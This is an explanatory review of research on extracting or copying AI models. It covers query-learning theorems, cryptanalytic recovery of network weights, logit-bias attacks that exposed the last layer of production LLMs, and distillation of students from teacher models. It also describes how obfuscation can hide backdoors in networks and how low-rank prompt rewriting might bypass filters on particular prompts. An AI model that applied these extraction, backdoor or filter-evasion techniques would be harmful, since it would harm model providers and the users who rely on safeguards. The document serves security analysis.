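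The proof starts from pseudorandom functions that shallow circuits can compute, and turns the circuits into networks. Those functions take bits as inputs, but a network also accepts numbers such as 0.01, which might reveal more. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues use a construction by Daniely and Vardi. If *f* is the pseudorandom function and *z* the list of real inputs, the network computes

ReLU(*f*(sign(*z*)) − bad(*z*)).

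Here sign(*z*) replaces each number in *z* with 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The function bad(*z*) is public and is large whenever some number in *z* is too close to zero for the network to round it reliably. Anyone who can query *f* on bits can therefore work out the network's output on any real-valued input, so being able to query such inputs gives the learner no advantage.

These networks are hard to learn because they were designed to be. The theorem shows that no learner works for every network of this size, but it leaves open whether the networks developers train are hard to learn.

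### Shallow networks and attention

Queries are much more powerful when the network has one hidden layer. Chen and colleagues report that in 2021 Chen, Klivans and Meka found an efficient algorithm that uses queries to learn any such ReLU network with a small average error on normally distributed inputs. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives an algorithm that learns these networks exactly, assuming the weights are in general position, meaning that there are no special coincidences among them. The paper also covers many networks with two hidden layers, including most of those whose first hidden layer has fewer neurons than the second and fewer neurons than the network has inputs. The question is still open for networks between these and the hard ones with six hidden layers.

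Being able to choose inputs helps the learner. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn from random inputs when the outputs contain a little random noise. Query learners also get exact answers, so their advantage does not come only from choosing inputs.

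Language models also use attention, which lets a network combine information from different tokens. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies one attention head, the basic unit of this mechanism, that outputs a single number. Each token is a vector of *d* numbers. The head uses a *d* × *d* matrix *W* to compute each token's weight, and a vector *v* to turn the weighted average of the tokens into the output.

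If the input is a single token, that token gets all the weight and the output is a linear function of it. The learner can therefore find *v* in *d* queries, just as it found the bank's weights. To find *W*, it sends sequences of two tokens. Suppose *d* = 1, so tokens, *W* and *v* are all single numbers. The learner sends the token 1 and gets 2, so *v* = 2. It then sends the sequence (2, 1). If the first token gets weight *a*, the output is 2 × (2*a* + 1 − *a*) = 2 + 2*a*. If the output is 3.5, then *a* = 0.75. The head's formula for this sequence is *a* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵂ), so *W* is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10.

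In general, each two-token query gives one linear equation for the entries of *W*, so the learner needs *d* + *d*² queries, or 1,001,000 for *d* = 1,000. If the answers contain small errors, Bhattamishra and colleagues can still recover *W* and *v* approximately, as long as the sizes of the parameters meet certain conditions.

Real models use many heads at once and sum their outputs, which makes individual heads hard to pick out. Two heads with the same *W* always give the same weights to the tokens, so no query can separate their vectors *v*. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads and recover the rest. They send one altered token followed by *m* copies of another token. As *m* grows, each head gives the altered token less weight, in proportion to *r*/(*m* + *r*), where *r* differs for each head. With *H* heads, the answers for 2*H*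 values of *m* are enough to work out every *r*.

The method needs exactly 4*Hd*² − 2*H* + 1 queries, which is about 28 million for *H* = 12 heads and *d* = 768. It also extends to a small version of the Transformer, the standard design for language models, with one attention layer and one ReLU layer, if the ReLU layer meets further conditions. But the main theorem assumes exact answers and exact arithmetic. Errors in the answers can cause many times larger errors in the recovered parameters, and no single limit on how much larger applies to all models.

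Both attention results also assume that the learner can submit any vectors. Users of a chatbot can send only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model turns each token into a vector that the users did not choose.

### Language models of low rank

Another line of research concerns regularities in the text a model produces, whatever the network's design. The model can be described by a table with one row for every possible beginning of a text and one column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability that the model follows that beginning with that continuation. The model has rank *S* if *S* well-chosen rows are enough to express every other row as a weighted sum.

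A simple example is a machine that switches between two hidden states, cheerful and gloomy, and produces words with probabilities that depend on the state. If a beginning makes the cheerful state 30% likely, that beginning's row is 0.3 times the row for the cheerful state plus 0.7 times the row for the gloomy one. Every other row is also a weighted sum of these two, so the table has rank at most 2. Such machines are called hidden Markov models, and the table for one with *S* hidden states has rank at most *S*.

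*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that an efficient learner can copy any language model of low rank. In each query, the learner submits the beginning of a text and gets back one random continuation, without any probabilities. The number of queries grows polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and 1/η, where η is the permitted error. With η = 0.01, the learner has at least a 99% chance of producing a copy that assigns any set of texts a probability within one percentage point of the original's.

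The learner estimates the rows for a few beginnings and records how they change as the text gets longer. Small errors could multiply with every token, so the copy corrects them at each step as it generates text. Returning only text would not protect a provider from this learner. But Liu and Moitra do not show that modern language models have low rank.

The evidence is better for logits than for probabilities. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, made similar tables from the logits of a wide range of open models and found that low-rank tables approximate them well. They wrote the row for a target prompt as a weighted sum of the rows for nonsensical prompts, then used the weights to produce a coherent reply to the target while querying the model only on the nonsensical ones. They note that this might get around filters that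 block particular prompts.

A second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), gives an efficient learner for models whose logits have approximately low rank. The learner needs access to the next-token logits after any text. Random samples of text would not be enough, because even models of logit rank 2 can encode noisy parity, a problem that theorists widely believe to be intractable.

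The theorem assumes that the error of the best rank-*d* table shrinks like 1/*d*ᶜ for some large constant *c*, which is faster than real models seem to allow. In the open model OLMo2-1b, Golowich and colleagues measured a rate of about 1/*d*⁰·¹. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank 1,024 times as high. They did run a simplified version of the learner on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. Their rank-4,000 copy wrote readable but clumsy sentences, such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house".

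### Triggers that queries miss

An approximate copy can pass every test and still lack something in the original. Suppose a consultancy builds the bank's scoring program and adds a secret rule that approves the loan if the last digits of the applicant's data spell a certain 128-bit password. The query learner from the start of the section still recovers the linear function with its 1,001 queries. Its copy gives the same score as the original for every applicant that anyone is likely to test, so its fidelity is practically 100%. But the copy is not functionally equivalent to the original, because it lacks the secret rule, which no efficient learner could find from queries.

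Kalavasis and colleagues use a similar example, in which the consultancy sells applicants small changes to their records that guarantee approval. They describe earlier work by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), who showed how to add such a backdoor to any neural network using digital signatures. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody with only query access can find an input on which the altered network differs from the original. The signatures also prevent an applicant who has seen some altered records from producing new ones.

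A backdoor triggered by a plain password would be obvious to anyone reading the code. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that obfuscation can make a backdoor undetectable even to someone who has all the network's weights, assuming indistinguishability obfuscation and functions that are hard to reverse exist. A simplified version of the argument uses a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short secret into a longer string that looks random. The network applies the generator to 128 bits of the input and activates the backdoor if the result equals a stored 256-bit string *c*.

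1. Suppose the developer chooses *c* at random. The generator has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, so *c* is almost certainly not one of them. The backdoor can then never activate, and the network computes the same function as a clean one. After padding both to the same size, an indistinguishability obfuscator makes them impossible to tell apart efficiently.
2. Suppose instead that the developer runs the generator on a secret password and stores the output as *c*. The backdoor now works, but nobody can tell this *c* from a random one.

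A network with a working backdoor therefore looks like one whose backdoor doesn't work, which in turn looks like a clean network. Here obfuscation hides something that queries would not have revealed, but it benefits a dishonest developer. An honest developer could use the same method to hide a secret query that identifies the program as its own. This mark would survive in an exact copy of the program, but not in a copy trained on the program's ordinary answers, because those answers don't depend on the mark.

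A trigger is harder to find than a rare skill because nobody can guess what to ask. If a model is unusually good at maritime law, random questions will mostly miss this, but a competitor who suspects it can ask about maritime law.

Even without a trigger, a model can be easy to approximate well but hard to copy exactly. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) studied APIs that list the possible next tokens in order of probability but do not give the probabilities. The rankings are enough to approximate the model's final layer. But each model can produce only certain rankings, and finding another model with exactly the same set is NP-hard. The provider can prevent the approximation by listing only a few top tokens, while still listing enough to identify the model.

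### What the theorems imply for real models

A network can belong to a class that is provably efficient to learn and still be impractical to copy. *Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies deep networks whose neurons raise their inputs to an even power, with no negative weights after the first layer. Its learner recovers one layer at a time, using the layers it has found to choose inputs that test the next one. For a network with *L* layers and *d* inputs, the number of queries grows roughly like *d* to the power *L*². That is far fewer than learning the network as an arbitrary polynomial would take, but it still comes to about 10⁴⁸ for four layers and 1,000 inputs. If no faster learner exists, an obfuscator could protect such a network very well, even though its function is learnable in theory.

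It is just as unreliable to infer from hardness proofs that a chatbot is hard to learn from queries. The networks that Chen and colleagues prove hard to learn have outputs that look random, whereas a chatbot's answers must follow patterns to be useful. Those patterns are why a developer could train the model on examples. That training shows that an efficient process can find a function that does the same job, though it doesn't prove that a competitor can reproduce every detail of the model.

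Learnability also depends on what the attacker already knows. If a competitor knows *b* and all but ten of the bank's weights, ten queries are enough to find the rest. An attacker who already knows the whole function needs no queries. The theorems about networks mostly assume that the attacker knows the general design but nothing about the weights. A real competitor might start from a public model that already writes fluent text, and use the query answers only to train it on what it lacks.

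The theorems are about reproducing a particular function, but a competitor usually wants task accuracy. Even if a model contains parts that no query learner could recover, the competitor can do without them unless they help with the work that customers pay for.

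## Experiments that recover a network's weights from its answers

Researchers have recovered the weights of trained networks to many decimal places using only the networks' answers. The networks were small, and the attacks rely on changing the inputs by tiny amounts, which a chatbot's users cannot do.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, started the current line of work by treating weight recovery as code-breaking. Many ciphers, like neural networks, alternate between a secret linear step and a simple public one, so methods for finding a cipher's key can help find a network's weights. The attacker they consider can send queries and see the outputs but cannot measure timing or power use. They note that this setting covers obfuscated models released to the public as well as APIs.

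### How kinks reveal weights

A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces. Each ReLU either passes on its input unchanged or outputs zero, so as the network's input moves in a straight line, its output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off. This happens when the input to the neuron's ReLU passes through zero, and the slope of the network's output suddenly changes there. The positions of these kinks depend on the weights.

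Network A from the earlier table has two inputs and two neurons, and computes

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 4 ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 6 ReLU(*x*₁ − 2*x*₂).

Suppose an attacker who doesn't know the weights holds *x*₂ at 1 and varies *x*₁. At *x*₁ = 0 the output is 4 and the slope is 4. At *x*₁ = 3 the output is 10 and the slope is −2. The slopes differ, so there is at least one kink in between. If there is only one, it must be where the two lines meet, at *x*₁ = 2 with an output of 12. The attacker queries (2, 1), gets 12, and has found the kink. Any other answer would have meant several kinks, and the attacker would have split the interval and tried again.

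The attacker then takes a small step to either side of the kink, adds the two outputs and subtracts twice the output at the kink. Neurons that don't switch cancel out, which leaves only the one that does. Steps of 0.1 give:

| Inputs changed | Outputs on the two sides | Sum minus 24 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 11.8 and 11.6 | −0.6 |
| *x*₂ | 12.4 and 10.4 | −1.2 |
| both together | 12.8 and 10.6 | −0.6 |

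The second result is twice the first, so the neuron's weight for *x*₂ has twice the magnitude of its weight for *x*₁. If the weights had the same sign, changing both inputs together would have given −1.8. It gave −0.6, so the signs are opposite and the ratio of the weights is 1 to −2.

The weights could still be either 1 and −2 or −1 and 2, depending on which side of the kink the neuron is active. Suppose the attacker has found in the same way that the other neuron depends on *x*₁ + *x*₂. Raising *x*₁ by 0.1 and lowering *x*₂ by 0.1 doesn't change that other neuron's value, but the output falls from 12 to 10.2. The opposite step leaves the output at 12, so the neuron being tested is off on that side, and its weights are 1 and −2. Their overall size remains unknown, but rescaling a neuron does not change the function. Once the attacker has the hidden layer, solving linear equations gives the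 outgoing weights.

In a deeper network, the attacker collects many kinks and applies the same calculation to each. Kinks from the first layer repeatedly produce the same few sets of weights, while kinks from deeper layers produce unrelated results that the attacker can discard. The attacker can then compute the first layer's output for any input and start on the second layer.

Weights are harder to recover in deeper layers because the attacker cannot freely choose the inputs to an inner layer. At any one kink, about half of the neurons in the previous layer output zero, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attacker has to combine information from several kinks to recover each neuron. Errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover, so they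 added a step that refines each layer before moving on to the next.

### From one hidden layer to eight

The largest network in the 2020 experiments had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 parameters (weights and added constants). It was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The deepest network had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters, and recovering its parameters took about 228,000 queries.

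The signs were the main obstacle to attacking larger networks. The method for finding them in network A works only if the attacker can change one neuron's total without affecting the others in its layer. When that was impossible, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs, which for a layer of 256 neurons would mean 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaces this search with a statistical test. The attacker nudges the input in the direction that changes one neuron's total the most, then in the opposite direction. The change passes through to the output if the neuron is on, but the ReLU blocks it if the neuron is off. The other neurons add noise, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 kinks and combines the results. The time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the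 network.

They tried this on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. But they tested only the recovery of signs, and assumed that the 2020 method had already found everything else. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2020 method failed in practice beyond the third hidden layer. Sometimes it had too few independent equations to determine a neuron's weights, and sometimes it wrongly assigned neurons from deeper layers to the layer under attack.

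Liu and colleagues fixed both problems and carried out the first complete attack that runs in polynomial time. The networks they attacked had eight hidden layers of only eight neurons each. On the CIFAR-10 network, they recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, but the copy had every weight it needed for only about 73% of inputs. A single missing weight in the fourth layer affected 23% of inputs. When they widened the layers to 16 neurons on MNIST, rounding errors built up and the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

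### When the attacker sees only a label

A service that returns only a label, such as "dog" or "cat", without a score hides most of the kinks. Carlini and colleagues expected this to defeat their attack, and it did. But an attacker can still find the boundary between two labels by testing inputs between a "dog" and a "cat". This boundary is flat until a neuron switches, and then it usually bends. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) showed how to follow the boundary from bend to bend and work out the weights from its shape.

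The researchers tested the parts of this method on a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters. This was not a complete attack, because they used the network's internals to calculate the direction of the boundary and, when attacking each layer, assumed they had recovered the earlier layers perfectly. They also left out the time needed to sort the bends by neuron, which could have taken weeks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up that sorting by several orders of magnitude in tests on fully connected networks and LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network.

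Some neurons are active for almost every input, so the attacker rarely sees them switch off. Ito, Miura and Todo argued in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that such neurons can block a label-only attack, and proposed finding these neurons' weights through the next layer.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) then reported the first label-only attack completed on trained deep networks without looking inside them. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. To find a neuron's sign, the attacker compares the direction of the boundary on the two sides of a bend. The neuron's weights influence this direction only on the side where the neuron is active, so the boundary's alignment with those weights varies more on that side. About 50 bends per neuron are usually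 enough, and the attacker has already collected these to find the weights.

The table lists the largest or deepest test from each of the main experiments. Two of the experiments tested only parts of an attack, so they have no total query count.

| Experiment | Answers | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Scores | 1 | 100,480 | 3 million | Under 1 hour | Largest output error about 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
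| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Scores | 8 | 1.25 million | – | About 30 minutes on 256 cores | Signs only |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | 4 | 935,370 | – | About 16 hours for weights and 8.5 for signs, on 256 cores | Weights usually correct to 18 bits or more |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Scores | 8 | About 25,000 | 930 million | 19.5 hours | Error below 0.04% on about three-quarters of inputs |
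| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | 6 | About 14,000 | 106 billion | Over 1 hour, not counting the initial queries | Same label on 99.9% of test inputs |

The label-only attack in the last row used about 7.5 million queries per parameter, compared with about 30 for the attack in the first row, though that network had only one hidden layer. Ito and colleagues tested their copies on random noise, not pictures, so they did not measure how well the copies recognise digits.

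Larger networks are difficult to recover even with access to their internals. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), the attackers could see a network's gradients, hidden values and parameters during part of the attack, but their copies of two CIFAR-10 networks agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time.

### The last layer of a language model

The last layer of a language model is exposed for a different reason. The earlier layers produce a list of numbers called the hidden state, and the last layer multiplies it by a matrix to get one logit per token. The hidden state usually has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, so the logits cannot vary independently.

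Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the hidden state has two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂. Let the logits be *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₁ + *h*₂ and 2*h*₁ − *h*₂. Then:

- The hidden state (3, 1) gives the logits (3, 1, 4, 5).
- The hidden state (1, 2) gives (1, 2, 3, 0).
- The hidden state (4, 3) gives (4, 3, 7, 5), which is the sum of the other two lists.

Every list of logits this model can produce is a weighted sum of the first two. For example, the model can never produce (3, 1, 4, 6). An attacker who collects enough lists will find that only two are independent, and will learn from this that the hidden state has two numbers.

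The attacker can also use the two lists as the columns of a matrix equivalent to the last layer's. It matches the original only up to a change of basis, because the attacker can't tell how the developer's model represents the hidden state. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the attacker needs slightly more than 4,096 lists.

In 2024 two groups applied this idea to OpenAI's commercial models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the whole last layer of two older models, Ada and Babbage, up to a change of basis, for under $20. Ada's hidden state had 1,024 numbers and Babbage's had 2,048. They also found the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that size at about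 4,096, using queries that cost under $1,000.

The API did not return all the logits. Shi and Fu (2026) note in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* that the attack combined the log probabilities of the top few tokens with a setting called logit bias, which lets a user raise the logit of any token. For example, adding 100 to an unlikely token's logit moves it into the top few. The difference between its log probability and that of another token in the top few equals the difference between their logits, so the attacker subtracts 100 to recover the original difference. Repeating this for each token gives all the logits, up to a constant added to every one.

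OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI, for instance, stopped the bias from affecting the probabilities its API returns. But hiding the probabilities is not always enough. Finlayson and colleagues later showed that a full ranking of the tokens also approximately reveals the last layer.

The last layer contains a small share of a large model's weights. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a hidden state of 10,000 numbers, it has 1.28 billion weights, or about 0.13% of the weights in a trillion-weight model.

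### How many answers exact recovery would need

A simple count gives a minimum number of text answers for recovering all the weights, whatever method the attacker uses. Suppose the model has a trillion weights of 8 bits each, and the attacker knows nothing about them in advance. The attacker then has to learn 8 × 10¹² bits. If the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, each token in an answer carries at most log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits, and an answer of 1,000 tokens carries at most about 17,000. The attacker therefore needs at least

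8 × 10¹² / 17,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁸ answers,

or about 470 million. Clever questions cannot get around this limit. With fewer answers, there would be more possible models than possible sets of replies, so some models would give identical replies and the attacker could not tell them apart.

The real number would be much higher. A token carries 17 bits only if the attacker considers every token in the vocabulary equally likely, and most text is far more predictable. If the attacker learns one bit per token, the minimum rises to 8 billion answers. The attacker also learns less from each new answer as their copy improves, because the copy can predict more of it. If the model picks its tokens at random, some of the remaining unpredictability comes from the random choices and reveals nothing about the weights.

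The count assumes that the weights are incompressible and that the attacker wants every bit. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, but ignoring it saves only about 118,000 bits for 10,000 neurons. Prior knowledge can save far more. If the developer started from a public model and changed it by adding 100 million secret 8-bit numbers, the minimum falls to about 47,000 answers. An approximate copy could also need far fewer bits, and a competitor who only wants similar capabilities doesn't need the weights at all.

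Returning logits would also lower the minimum number of answers. Each token's logits depend on a much shorter hidden state, which limits the information they supply. If the hidden state has 10,000 numbers of 16 bits, each token supplies about 160,000 bits, and the minimum is about 50,000 answers of 1,000 tokens. Counting all 128,000 logits as independent 16-bit numbers would give about 2 million bits per token and a minimum of only about 3,900 answers, which is too low.

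Even for text, the minimum is too low to protect a valuable model. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 470 million answers would cost $4.7 million and 8 billion would cost $80 million, while a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Someone with an obfuscated copy would pay only for the computing.

The lack of an efficient method limits attackers much more than the amount of information in each answer does. The six-layer network that Ito and colleagues copied has about 14,000 parameters, which take up about 900,000 bits even at 64 bits each. A choice between ten labels carries at most 3.3 bits, so recovering the parameters would take at least about 270,000 answers, and the attack used almost 400,000 times as many.

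### Attention, rounding and sampling

No published attack recovers the inner layers of a frontier model from its text answers. The closest results come from experiments on parts of language models that researchers separated from the rest of the model.

Many language models have no ReLU kinks to find. Each hidden unit in their feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes the first through a smooth function, and multiplies the result by the second. Shi and Fu recover such blocks by measuring how the output curves and by comparing the outputs for *x* and −*x*. For a common choice of smooth function, the average of the two outputs contains half the product of each unit's two sums, so the sign of the first sum can be determined from it. Half the difference between the outputs does not depend on that sign, so the remaining numbers are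 easier to find.

Shi and Fu tested the method on blocks from the open models Qwen, Llama and Gemma. For six Qwen layers, with high-precision arithmetic and 128 of the outputs, the median error was below 0.001%. With the less precise formats tested, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no copy had every stored weight exactly right. All these tests relied on direct access to the block's inputs and outputs, which users of a complete model don't have. Shi and Fu write that working out a block's responses from the final outputs "remains unsolved".

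Attention adds another difficulty. The query learners described earlier can recover small attention models from precise numerical outputs, but they do not provide a way to recover an attention layer that sits between dozens of other layers.

Rounding removes the small differences that these attacks measure. With steps of 0.001 around the kink in network A, the attacker would look for a difference of 0.006 between numbers close to 12. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the next number after 12 is 12.0625, so the difference would disappear. Larger steps would help in such a tiny network, but in a large one they would cross many other kinks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that existing attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple networks, and do not apply to the larger 16-bit image networks it studies. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering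 in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) still deals with fully connected ReLU networks.

If a model picks its tokens at random, the attacker can estimate a probability by asking the same question many times. Estimating a probability near 50% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 250,000 samples, and each extra decimal place takes 100 times as many. If the model always picks the most likely token, the attacker sees only labels. The label-only attacks find a boundary by moving the input towards it in ever smaller steps, but there is no text halfway between two tokens. Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed text inputs and Transformers among the problems they left open.

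These obstacles give developers another reason to obfuscate the whole path from text to text. An obfuscated program that accepted arbitrary vectors and returned 64-bit scores would give an attacker much more useful data. But restricting the program to text has not been proven secure, and label-only attacks are improving. The first recent attack, published in 2024, worked on networks with at most four hidden neurons, while the 2026 attack recovered networks with up to 96.

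## Experiments on how much capability distillation carries over

Nobody has recovered the inner weights of a large language model from its answers, but researchers routinely use such answers to train other models, called students, that can do much of what the large model does. In competition mathematics, students have closed most of the gap with their teachers after training on between 1,000 and 800,000 answers. They have improved less in areas the answers did not cover, and have sometimes got worse.

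### Training on probabilities and on text

A teacher's full list of probabilities is the richest material a student can learn from. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the standard method. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the teacher's probabilities after flattening at temperature *T*, and let *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on be the student's at the same temperature. Training reduces the cross-entropy,

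−(*p*₁ log *q*₁ + *p*₂ log *q*₂ + …),

which is smallest when the two lists of probabilities are equal. Each training step pushes the student's logit for option *i* in proportion to *p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ, so the logit goes up if the student's probability is too low and down if it is too high.

Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on 60,000 handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

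With language models, the options are the possible next tokens. Suppose that after "The soup was", the teacher gives "hot" 70%, "cold" 20% and "salty" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. At *T* = 1, training on the full list pushes "hot" up by 0.2 and the other two down by 0.1 each.

If the provider returns only text, the student sees a single word, and training treats that word as if its probability were 100%. If the word is "hot", the step pushes "hot" up by 0.5, "cold" down by 0.3 and "salty" down by 0.2. If it is "salty", the step pushes "salty" up by 0.8 and the others down. Averaged over many samples, these pushes come to 0.2 up and 0.1 down, the same as with the full list. The student therefore learns the same probabilities from text in the long run, but the signal is much noisier, and the student rarely sees the same beginning twice. If the provider always returns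 the most likely token, the student cannot learn the other probabilities. *SODA* (2026) describes training on the teacher's text as the dominant approach when the teacher is a proprietary model.

### Training on the student's own attempts

A student that trains only on its teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps, it has about a 39% chance of making at least one in a 50-step task, and a mistake may put it in a situation that its training data doesn't contain.

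In on-policy distillation, the student writes first. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can run the teacher on the student's text and compare the two models' probabilities at every token. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) considers the harder case in which the teacher returns only text, so the developer must find a way to score the student's writing from the teacher's replies.

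Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a second network, called a discriminator, to score the teacher's replies higher than the student's. They rewarded the student for replies that the discriminator scored highly. As the student improved, the discriminator had to find subtler differences. A student with 14 billion parameters became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation of chat replies.

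The methods available to a copier depend on the kind of access:

| Access | Full probabilities | Teacher's text | Scoring the student's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | At every token |
| API that returns a few top probabilities | In part | Yes | At every token in part, or by whole answers |
| API that returns only text | No | Yes | By whole answers |
| Obfuscated program that outputs only text | No | Yes | By whole answers |

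Someone with open weights already has the model, so they would distil it mainly to get one that is smaller or cheaper to run. Everyone else can use distillation to get a model they could not otherwise have.

### Copies that sounded like ChatGPT

Chat evaluations, both automatic and human, can reward style rather than ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three open models on ChatGPT's answers: GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion). They took the answers from conversations users had shared online and from other public collections, and used training sets of 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

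About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which, and they rated around 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies did no better than the models they had started from, and on some tests they did worse.

Adding more data mostly improved the imitation of style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, and the copy with the most training data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT matched the first 83% of the time. One copy explained a machine learning method with the same layout and confidence as ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong.

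The researchers also tried copying one narrow skill. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31 on the test itself, and the LLaMA models scored as follows:

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted examples | 22 | 27 |

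The targeted examples closed 64% of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT, while the broad conversations widened it. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation works for specific tasks, but that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous dataset or a better base model. They had tried only plain training on text and simple ways of collecting it, and noted that more advanced methods might do better.

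### Reasoning traces and stronger students

Two years later, distillation gave much better results in mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and six students distilled from it. DeepSeek made the students by fine-tuning open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with R1, using only the text.

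For comparison, the company trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning instead. In this method, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The table gives percentage scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students; GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions; and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

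| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for reference | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

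On every test, the distilled 32B model beat the one trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Learning from a model that can already solve the problems takes less compute than discovering the solutions by trial and error. But someone has to train that model first, and Guo and colleagues expect that going beyond the best existing models will still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

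Every student scored lower than the teacher on all three tests, and the smallest student had by far the largest gap. It scored well above GPT-4o in mathematics but well below it in science and programming, so a high score in one subject doesn't make a student a general substitute for the teacher.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that distillation can work with far fewer examples. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and got a reasoning trace and an answer for each from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 from a wide range of topics, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 60% for the teacher.

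The choice of questions mattered more than the number. On AIME, a model trained on the 1,000 selected examples scored 50.0%, while one trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 examples raised the score to 53.3%, which is only one more problem out of AIME's 30. The traces didn't all have to be correct, since only 53.6% of the selected 1,000 reached the right answer. The student seems to have learned how to work through a problem, which a failed attempt can also demonstrate.

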